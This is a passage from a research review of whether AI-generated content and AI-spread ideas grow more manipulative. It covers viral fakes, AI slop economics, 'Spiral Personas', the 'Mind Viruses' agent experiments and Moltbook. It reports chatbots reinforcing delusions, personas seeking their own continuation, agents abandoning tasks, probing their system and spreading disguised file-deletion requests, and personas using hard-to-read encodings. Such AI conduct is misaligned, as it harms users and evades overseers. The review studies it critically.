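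This virality came more from likes than from reposts and replies. Real images and videos with misleading captions were slightly underrepresented among viral posts, but they prompted more reposts and replies relative to likes. Part of that difference may come from people arguing about the captions, because the measure combines reposts with replies. Such images and videos were also much more common than AI fakes, making up 60.2% of flagged images and 75.6% of flagged videos. They can deceive without any AI, for example by presenting an old photograph of one war as a new photograph of another.

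The number of AI-generated posts grew, often after companies released new image and video tools. These posts had an advantage among viral posts in most months, with peaks in mid-2024 and mid-2025, but Chrysidis and colleagues do not report that the advantage grew steadily. These are some of the few field data that follow AI-generated content over several years, but they don't measure whether the typical post became more manipulative.

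Evidence from Reddit is mixed. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, used classifiers to label 5,660 posts from five communities, including r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. Posts with AI-generated images and no misinformation averaged 1,809 upvotes, compared with 35,567 for posts with misinformation and no AI images. But chains of reposts that combined AI images with misinformation averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.6 for misinformation alone and 5.1 for AI images alone.

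The result for repost chains may partly reflect the method. The number of posts that classifiers flagged as misinformation and the number they flagged as AI-generated were among the best predictors of how widely a chain spread. Longer chains have more posts to flag, so these counts would tend to rise with length whatever caused the chain to spread. The misinformation classifier also agreed with human reviewers on only about 80% of the post titles they checked.

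### Conversations that people choose to publish

Public posts can be compared only with other public posts. Chatbot conversations allow a more direct comparison because researchers have collected both those that users chose to publish and those that they did not.

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 published conversations by searching the Internet Archive for public links to chats with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. WildChat contains more than three million conversations from a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let researchers collect and release what they wrote. WildChat users knew that others might read their conversations, but they didn't choose particular ones to share.

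Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, compared political conversations in these collections.

| | WildChat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with political content | 3.3% | 18.7% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a stance | 8.2% | 27.8% |

After adjusting for model type, language, length and topic, Zu found that political conversations in ShareChat were 11.8 percentage points more likely to be expressive, meaning the user offered opinions or arguments instead of, say, asking for information or help with a document. They were 16.9 points more likely to contain a user's stance when Zu also adjusted for what the user was trying to do.

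These figures describe only what users wrote, because Zu did not code the chatbots' replies. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her city should ban cars, then publishes the conversation. Zu's method records the same opinion whether the chatbot flattered her, corrected her or set out the evidence on both sides. She may have published the conversation because she was proud of her argument, or written it for an audience from the start, but in either case her opinion doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated her.

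Among conversations in which users took a stance, emotion was strongest on average in a third collection, LMSYS-Chat, rather than in the published conversations. LMSYS-Chat comes mainly from a website where people compare chatbots. People also take stances in conversations they haven't chosen to publish. In WildChat, the share of American users' political conversations that contained a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points when the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election.

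Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of chatbot replies in ShareChat as toxic, compared with a published figure of 5.18% for WildChat. WildChat contains only ChatGPT conversations, so the fairer comparison is with ShareChat's ChatGPT replies, of which 2.9% were flagged. Published conversations therefore seem to contain less toxic text from chatbots.

This may have more to do with the users than with selection of the replies. ShareChat users also wrote fewer toxic messages (2.9% compared with 6.05%), and on every platform in ShareChat, chatbots produced more toxic replies in conversations where the user was more toxic. Toxicity is a poor proxy for manipulation, because a polite reply can still flatter its reader into a bad decision.

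In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at how users responded when a chatbot made a claim or recommendation they could check. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 30.3% of these exchanges in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. This is some evidence that people don't mainly publish conversations in which they uncritically accepted what the chatbot said. But some users may publish a conversation because they caught the chatbot making a mistake, which would raise the ShareChat figure.

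Biswas and Lin also examined the chatbots' replies across both collections. Chatbots referred to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of these exchanges but included a written web address in only 1.33%, although some platforms displayed sources separately. An appeal to an authority that readers cannot identify encourages them to trust a claim without giving them a way to check it. Comparing how often such appeals appear in published and unpublished replies from the same model would be a better test of the parasite hypothesis than comparing users' opinions.

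Other differences between the collections are harder to adjust for. ShareChat includes Grok, which is built into X, where people discuss politics in public. ShareChat conversations average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat, so users have more chances to express a view. ShareChat users also chose a particular company's product, while WildChat users went to a free research service. Some of the differences Zu found may therefore come from who used each service, not from what people prefer to publish.

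A published conversation may not have spread. A user might create a link to show a colleague some code, and nobody else might open it. Of the five platforms, only Perplexity provided counts of views or shares, so for the other four, ShareChat doesn't show whether a conversation was read by one person or thousands.

### AI slop and the money behind it

Much of the AI-generated content that reaches large audiences comes from people who make it for money. Critics call it "AI slop", which Cambridge Dictionary defines as very low-quality online content, especially when AI creates it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute video with 186.5 million views in which a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring, but his partner leaves him for a rich white cat with a luxury car.

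The video-editing company Kapwing estimated that slop made up more than 20% of the videos YouTube's algorithm showed to new users (Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). Kapwing also examined 15,000 popular channels, the top 100 in each country, and found 278 that published only AI-generated videos. Together these channels had more than 63 billion views and might earn about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each on average.

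Platforms pay creators for attention regardless of how they attract it. MPR News (2025) explains that YouTube pays according to how many people watch a video and see its advertisements, and Fortune (2025) reports that Facebook bases payments on engagement, views and plays. TikTok also bases its payments mainly on virality, according to Li and Banks, and as of August 2026 required creators to have had at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days.

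These payments can be worth a lot to people who make slop. PPC Land reports that many live in countries such as India, Vietnam and Pakistan, where the payments are large compared with local incomes. A student named Garilao told NPR, in a report that MPR News republished, that he earned $9,000 in one month from AI videos, more than he could expect to earn in a year at an entry-level job. Each video took him an hour or two, and he chose the stories by thinking of random dialogue he found funny.

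Other creators copy whatever is already popular. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Willison, 2024) quotes the news site 404 Media on an Indian YouTuber who taught people how to make money this way. He pointed to an AI-generated image of a man being eaten by bugs. It had received 700 likes within a few hours, and he estimated that it had earned its creator $100. His viewers could see which image had succeeded and make their own versions, so this is a clear case of selection. Selection favoured a shocking image here, but the image did not need to make anyone believe anything.

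AI-generated content can make money with far fewer views because it costs less to produce. Suppose a platform pays $1 for every 1,000 views. A video that takes $200 worth of someone's time needs 200,000 views to break even, while an AI-generated video that costs $2 needs only 2,000. A creator can therefore profit from videos that hardly anyone likes, which weakens the pressure to make each one persuasive. But for the same $200, the creator can also make a hundred AI-generated versions and copy the one that does best.

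Some payments reward quantity directly. According to The Keyword, a Facebook programme guarantees $1,000 a month for three months to creators with at least 100,000 followers on another platform, and $3,000 to those with at least a million. They must post at least 15 short videos a month but can reuse AI-generated ones. The guaranteed payment doesn't depend on how well each video does, so it encourages creators to make videos cheaply but gives them no reason to manipulate viewers.

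### How platforms have responded

Most platforms do not restrict payments for AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 27 social media platforms that describe how they govern AI-generated content. These platforms most commonly label it or apply the same rules as they do to other posts, while fewer limit how creators can earn money from it.

YouTube has become one of the stricter platforms. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (June 2026) reported that it had closed 16 channels with a total of 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that let viewers identify slop. Such surveys would add viewers' stated preferences to a system that otherwise relies heavily on their behaviour. However, human creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too.

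The following month, YouTube clarified which channels could not earn advertising income. The rules cover channels that upload large numbers of repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, or videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive topics, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026). YouTube thus treats low quality and manipulation as separate problems. It still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules, according to McClure's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (2026).

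Other measures target cheap or automated production, whether or not the content manipulates anyone. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reported in December that YouTube would stop paying for AI-generated music because it wanted to promote work by humans. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Meta took action against about 500,000 accounts for "spammy behavior" in the first half of 2025. These measures could reduce slop without making the remaining content more honest.

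### Manipulative, or eye-catching and cheap?

Slop includes both harmless fiction and deception. Viewers can watch the ginger cat's story to the end without believing in him. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* mentions Facebook images of "Shrimp Jesus" and of a homeless veteran holding a badly worded sign. Viewers don't have to believe in "Shrimp Jesus" either, but someone who mistakes the veteran for a real person may like or share the picture out of sympathy.

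People who complain about slop describe both kinds. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term "slop". The most common complaints concerned visual flaws, such as distorted faces and cats with human bodies. Users also objected to videos of cruelty to animals, and to falsehoods such as invented celebrity deaths and staged political endorsements. The cruelty videos may hold people's attention by causing distress they would rather not feel, which is closer to manipulation than visual flaws are. But the posts and comments came from people already critical of slop, so they cannot show how common each kind is among the videos that spread.

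On present evidence, the AI-generated content that spreads is mainly eye-catching and cheaply made. A minority is manipulative, but nobody has measured how large that minority is. On LinkedIn, post length and the absence of links explain nearly all of the gain in engagement. On X, AI-generated falsehoods spread further than other falsehoods, even though they are less believable, less harmful and more often about entertainment. On video platforms, creators can earn money from stories that deceive nobody. The strongest evidence against this overall picture is that harmful and negative posts on X got more reposts, which suggests that harm increases reposts more than likes.

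One of the clearest cases of manipulation involves a different source of income, product sales. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Slop* page featured an investigation into how a company called Rosabella used AI-generated content to sell supplements through TikTok's shop, including products that had been recalled. The investigation quotes advice to use a 50-year-old avatar when selling health products to a 50-year-old. Buyers can come to trust an invented person their age as if that person were a real customer. The seller gains when a viewer buys, even if the viewer never shares the video, so the pressure to deceive comes from the sale and not from the need to spread.

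## Do personas and ideas that spread through AI systems become more harmful?

In the spring of 2025, Reddit users began posting long mystical texts by ChatGPT characters they said they had "awakened". These characters, called Spiral Personas, fit Douglas's argument unusually well because they encouraged their users to help create more like them.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts of these personas, mostly on Reddit. She collected the cases by hand, without AI tools, in case a model sabotaged the work. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o. The timing suggests that an update on 27 March was responsible, since OpenAI's sycophantic update came about four weeks later. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but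 OpenAI released it on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the rise.

In a typical case, a user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement the chatbot had written about its own consciousness. The account posted less about the user's earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote more and more of the posts. Many users and personas then started a project together, such as an online community, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, the organisation CivAI found that about 30% of the personas it tracked had such projects.

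Users also posted "seeds", short prompts that get a chatbot to adopt this sort of character. Lopez tried a few on a later version of ChatGPT, and they worked about half the time. A "spore" stores the details of one persona so that its user can bring it back in a new chat or on another company's model. Seeds are shared content. People usually made spores for themselves, so most are closer to single-user content, although some users posted theirs widely.

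Lopez stresses that psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, was the exception. Many cases seemed fairly benign to her, and the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She still called most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs. These are one person's judgements of public posts and a few transcripts. She also could not find personas whose users never posted about them, so she had no private relationships to compare with the public ones. Her cases cannot test Douglas's prediction that personas which get users to post do more harm.

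TechRepublic cites an estimate of roughly 10,000 such cases on five online platforms at some time in 2025, but calls the number uncertain. That would be about one case for every 50,000 people who used ChatGPT each week that spring.

### Are the users hosts or sympathisers?

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that Lopez had described the texts in detail but said little about what users believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious and mistreated may post on its behalf out of sympathy, much as people campaign for prisoners or animals. This might be misguided, but the user chooses to do it, unlike a parasite's host. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes people put up large buildings and read it aloud in them, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true.

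Another reader replied that personas that claim to be conscious will spread better whether or not they are. The first commenter answered that this prediction already depends on psychology, because it assumes that people believe such claims and want to help. Without knowing users' reasons, nobody could predict which personas would spread.

Lopez agreed that most users acted from ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity. But she thought many were also driven by self-importance, which the chatbot had encouraged by telling them they were among the first to join a new era. She did not think their willingness settled the matter, since an ant infected with a fungus might be happy to spread it. She thought some of the relationships seemed to be harmless, if unusual, friendships, and she used "parasite" only where she saw harm.

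Sympathy doesn't rule out manipulation either. A chatbot that begs its user not to let it be forgotten gives that user a good reason to act if it is conscious, but exploits the user's kindness if it is not. Lopez takes the possibility of consciousness seriously, and nobody has settled the question, so it is unclear whether some of these pleas are manipulative. The personas' own accounts are little help. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a post in which one persona admits to manipulating its user, but a model can write a confession whether or not it is true.

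### The same beliefs in private

Similar beliefs can do severe harm without spreading. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes private conversations in which AI sentience was a recurring theme. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. Another user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs and that its employees therefore had to die.

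*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites a count by the Human Line Project of almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Neither this count nor Lopez's collection gives a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. Some of these people may have posted about their beliefs. But the chat logs show a chatbot cutting a user off from contrary evidence in a conversation with no other audience.

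### Douglas's predictions

*Persona Parasitology* makes four predictions and names late 2026 as the time to check the one about distinct strains.

| Prediction | What Douglas expected |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains | Within about a year, some personas would specialise in long relationships and others in spreading quickly, with different platforms and kinds of user |
| Shared traits | Traits that help personas spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, would last, while spirals and alchemical symbols would be less stable |
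| Evasion | If AI companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear within months |
| A split in harm | Very mild and severe cases would both continue, with fewer in between |

Nobody has published a comparison of personas that spread by different routes, so the prediction about strains remains untested. The existing reports count slightly against it. Douglas wrote that it would be a bad sign for his approach if the same personas spread by several routes, and Lopez had already found that projects often combined seeds, online communities and manifestos meant for future training data. TechRepublic also describes similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and different companies' models. But most of this evidence dates from 2025, before separate strains had much time to develop.

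There may also have been too few users for strains to develop. Lopez noticed the phenomenon dying down in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that users were fighting its retirement again. Douglas accepts that strains would take longer to appear if the personas stayed rare, but adds that parasitology would then be little help in predicting what happens next.

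Douglas's prediction about shared traits has some support. CivAI found that users moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and TechRepublic describes conversations that drifted towards AI rights and requests to spread the chatbot's message. But Lopez had documented these traits before Douglas made the prediction, so finding them again is only weak confirmation. Tracking whether the spirals and symbols faded while the campaigning continued would be a better test, but nobody has done this.

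No one has measured evasion either. Lopez described two personas that switched to an encoding that people cannot easily read, and others that wrote in strings of symbols. When she asked several models to translate one symbolic message, their answers agreed only on vague themes, so the symbols were a poor way to pass on secret instructions. She also noticed that when moderators removed the personas' posts from ordinary Reddit communities, users often set up their own. This let users get around the moderation without the personas having to change.

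Douglas was least sure about the split in harm. Testing it would require measuring harm in a representative sample of personas at two different times. Existing collections are not representative. Satisfied users post about their companions, and the worst cases reach journalists and courts, but someone who wastes a few months on a persona and then loses interest may never tell anyone. Moderate cases would therefore be missing from the record even if they were the most common.

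### Ideas selected to spread between AI agents

The best evidence on selection comes from laboratory experiments. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an AI agent (a model that can act on its own, for instance by writing files and sending messages) to pass them on to other agents. They had a language model write many versions of a message, tested how well each one spread, and had the model produce new variations on the most successful. They repeated this over many rounds.

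In one setting, six agents worked on a shared software project, and one of them started with an idea to promote. Two of the ideas were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AIs) and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country). The researchers counted an agent as infected if the notes it left at the end clearly advocated the idea.

The harmful ideas generally spread less well than the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted only the benign ideas, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted both kinds. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Where it spread, agents often dropped their assigned work, wrote files to preserve the idea and discussed isolating agents that had not joined them. They rarely went further, though in one of 20 trials an agent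 probed the computer system it was running on.

This result contradicts one step in Douglas's argument, his expectation that nothing would select against harm to people once ideas passed directly between AIs. Harmful goals were selected against because many models are trained to reject them and will not pass them on.

The second setting was a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent's conversation was erased after a meeting, so an idea survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. Many ideas kept spreading but lost their original content. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on their computing infrastructure. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the promise to treat the next agent as real. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that retelling often made a message more acceptable to the agents. To preserve the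 original ideology, the researchers had to select for it as well as for spread, and many versions that did well in short chains still lost it in longer ones.

The researchers also tested four messages that asked agents to do something unwanted, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four spread on both main models. The successful messages presented the action as useful, such as by describing the deletion as tidying up a shared computer. This is the clearest case in these experiments of selection favouring deception, because a request that agents would refuse if they understood it can spread only in disguise. But the researchers chose the harmful actions themselves, and the model that wrote the variations may have tended to write such disguises from the start.

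Agents with one of these messages in their core instructions passed it on in 55% of their meetings. As with the *R*₀ of a parasite, the message spreads further if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, which would take two meetings with uninfected agents (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). Agents that had saved the message in an ordinary file instead passed it on in only 17% of their meetings, so each would need six such meetings (6 × 0.17 = 1.02).

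Adding a short warning about self-spreading messages to an agent's instructions nearly stopped the messages from spreading. The researchers tried to select new versions that could get past the warning, but it kept working. In many cases, the warned agent even persuaded the infected one to remove the message. Agents with work to do also spread the messages less, mostly because they got distracted. These results are evidence that the messages don't quickly evolve to evade a warning, though the researchers did not try every way of producing new versions, and a determined attacker might do better.

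### A shared style

Many of the successful messages sounded like spiral personas. They referred to consciousness, memory, resonance and networks of "nodes", whatever idea they were supposed to promote. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether selection had produced this style by comparing messages that had been through selection with new ones that had not.

| Theme | New messages | Messages after selection |
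|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 79% |
| Fake technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came largely from the model that wrote the messages. Other models produced them too. This could also explain why spiral personas looked alike. If models tend to write this way about awakening and spreading, two users could get the same persona without either copying the other. Lopez found that users were sometimes upset to see what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts.

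Messages rewritten without the style spread less well on average, especially the harmful ones, and the researchers suggest that the style may make a harmful idea seem more acceptable. But some messages spread well without it. If the same is true of spiral personas, the symbols that Douglas expected to be unstable could last for years, and their survival would provide little evidence about selection.

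*Mind Viruses* compares harmful ideas with benign ones, but it was not designed to show whether ideas become more harmful over time, because the researchers chose how harmful each idea would be at the start. It also has no comparison group of messages selected to keep one user or agent satisfied.

### What repeated retelling does

Ideas can also change without anyone selecting them. In a transmission chain, each participant retells the previous one's version. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with several language models. Texts that started out very different tended to become more alike, more strongly in toxicity than in length. This effect was also stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom.

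In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains with Gemini 3 Flash. At each of 100 steps, they asked the model to share the important parts of a text with the next AI. One experiment started with five social media posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city, which differed only in how emotional they were. Another model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

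| Original post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low emotion | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Each of these chains started with a single post. Other chains started with all five posts combined in one text, so the posts competed for space as the model shortened it. In the combined chains, the strongest emotion in the text fell from 6.85 to 2.51. Both conditions ended up about equally muted. The average overall intensity was 2.24 for single posts and 2.03 for combined posts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

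Competition therefore did not favour emotional posts, although it often does when people choose what to share. In the experiment, a model was summarising posts, and nobody was choosing between them to impress friends or attract readers. "Alone" meant that a post appeared without competing posts in the text, not that it had to satisfy one user. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when AI relays content than about whether shared content is more manipulative than single-user content.

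Competition mattered more for arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara used texts about housing and campus speech that contained both strong (persuasive to people) and weak arguments. When the arguments shared a text, 25% of the key points in the strong ones survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When each argument was passed on separately, strong arguments did only slightly better for housing, and weak ones did slightly better for campus speech. Arguments for and against each policy survived about equally well. A persuasive argument is not necessarily sound, so competition could favour either good reasons or effective rhetoric.

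The type of emotion often survived even as its intensity fell. After 100 steps, 96% of anxious posts and 94% of angry posts kept their main emotion, but only 4% of disgusted posts did. Most of the disgusted posts became hopeful. When the model then rewrote the posts for a human reader, the proportion of anxious posts that stayed anxious fell to 27%, and many became hopeful. But models may behave differently in other tasks. Perez and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models, like people, tended to preserve negative information and threats when they retold stories.

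A text can become less emotional without becoming more honest. In the same study, researchers tracked 26 details in a 195-word news article, and only about nine remained at the end of the chain. Quotations and expressions of doubt were among the first to disappear. People who read the final versions of the study's texts rated them as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. A reader could therefore become too confident in a claim even though no step in the chain was meant to persuade anyone.

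### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, looks like a natural place to watch ideas spread between AIs. People register agents there, which regularly visit the site to read, post and comment. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used a language model to classify 673,127 posts. The model labelled 6.3% of them as propaganda, meaning that they used rhetorical techniques to push readers towards an attitude or action. Political propaganda made up 1.0% of all posts and 42% of political posts. Ten agents wrote 24% of it.

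*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a different definition of manipulation, which included flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience, and classified 12.88% of 228,684 posts as manipulative. The paper warns that this category may be too broad, and human reviewers disagreed with the classifier about it more often than about the other categories.

Propaganda posts received an average of 7.8 comments, compared with 7.0 for other posts. The difference is statistically significant but small, and a comment does not necessarily endorse the post. Even on political propaganda posts, 69% of comments were neither political nor propaganda. Jose and colleagues found limited evidence that commenters amplified the message.

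It is also doubtful that comments on Moltbook reflect what agents prefer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that under the site's standard instructions, agents were to check in every 30 minutes and perhaps comment. When a post received comments, the first usually arrived within a minute, and most comments had almost no words in common with the post. Posts that attracted any comments or votes averaged 147 words, and the rest averaged 34. If propaganda posts tend to be longer, length alone might explain their extra 0.8 comments.

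Votes on Moltbook carry even less information. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes, and a post's length and links were almost unrelated to the number of upvotes it got. The instructions that agents followed at each visit didn't include voting, so most agents rarely voted. An audience can select for certain kinds of posts only if it prefers some posts to others, and the votes show little sign of such a preference.

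In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) think that agents did respond to votes, because many wrote more posts after their most upvoted post than before it. But this could happen by chance. If an agent's most popular post is its third of 20, 85% of its posts will come afterwards even if it ignores votes. Feng and colleagues also found less conflict than in human communities, although conflict early in a discussion made later conflict more likely.

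### Who was really posting?

Much of what looked like AI culture on Moltbook may have come from people. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. Agents that follow a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and prompting by a person should make the timing less regular. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents with enough posts to classify looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that attracted worldwide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent.

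This method could be checked after a security failure took Moltbook offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, as Li would expect if people were operating them directly. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents were also irregular, because they acted in bursts too rapid for a person to produce. Unlike Li, they counted comments as well as posts, but their result suggests that software can also produce irregular timing. The 54.8% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of human influence.

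Some ideas did pass between agents, and not all were harmful. One that caught on was a method for catching errors. *Autoreflection* (2026) traces how an assistant for a Muslim household in Singapore introduced the term *isnad*, the chain of sources that scholars use to check a saying attributed to Muhammad. A prominent agent that wrote about security then popularised the term across the site.

The most heavily copied content was short, machine-readable messages for creating and trading a digital token, rather than ideologies or arguments. These messages made up 57.2% of all posts in Feng and colleagues' data, and agents published more than 356,000 of them in a single day. Such surges make percentages hard to compare over time. If token messages double the number of posts, the share of propaganda falls by half even though the amount of propaganda stays the same.

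Nobody has measured whether manipulation on Moltbook increased. Jose and colleagues did not examine changes over time. Li cites a report that positive sentiment fell by 43% in the site's first three days, but negative posts aren't necessarily manipulative, and thousands of new agents were joining at the time.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook and found several attempts, none very successful. They also built a local copy of the site and tried to select messages that would spread there through posts. This failed, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and partly because unrelated posts diluted the idea. The one version that spread moderately well relied on a conventional computer virus to rewrite agents' instructions. On a site where any post can reach any agent, someone with a harmful idea may do better by posting it thousands of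 times than by persuading agents to pass it on. Li found that four accounts had written about a third of all the comments.
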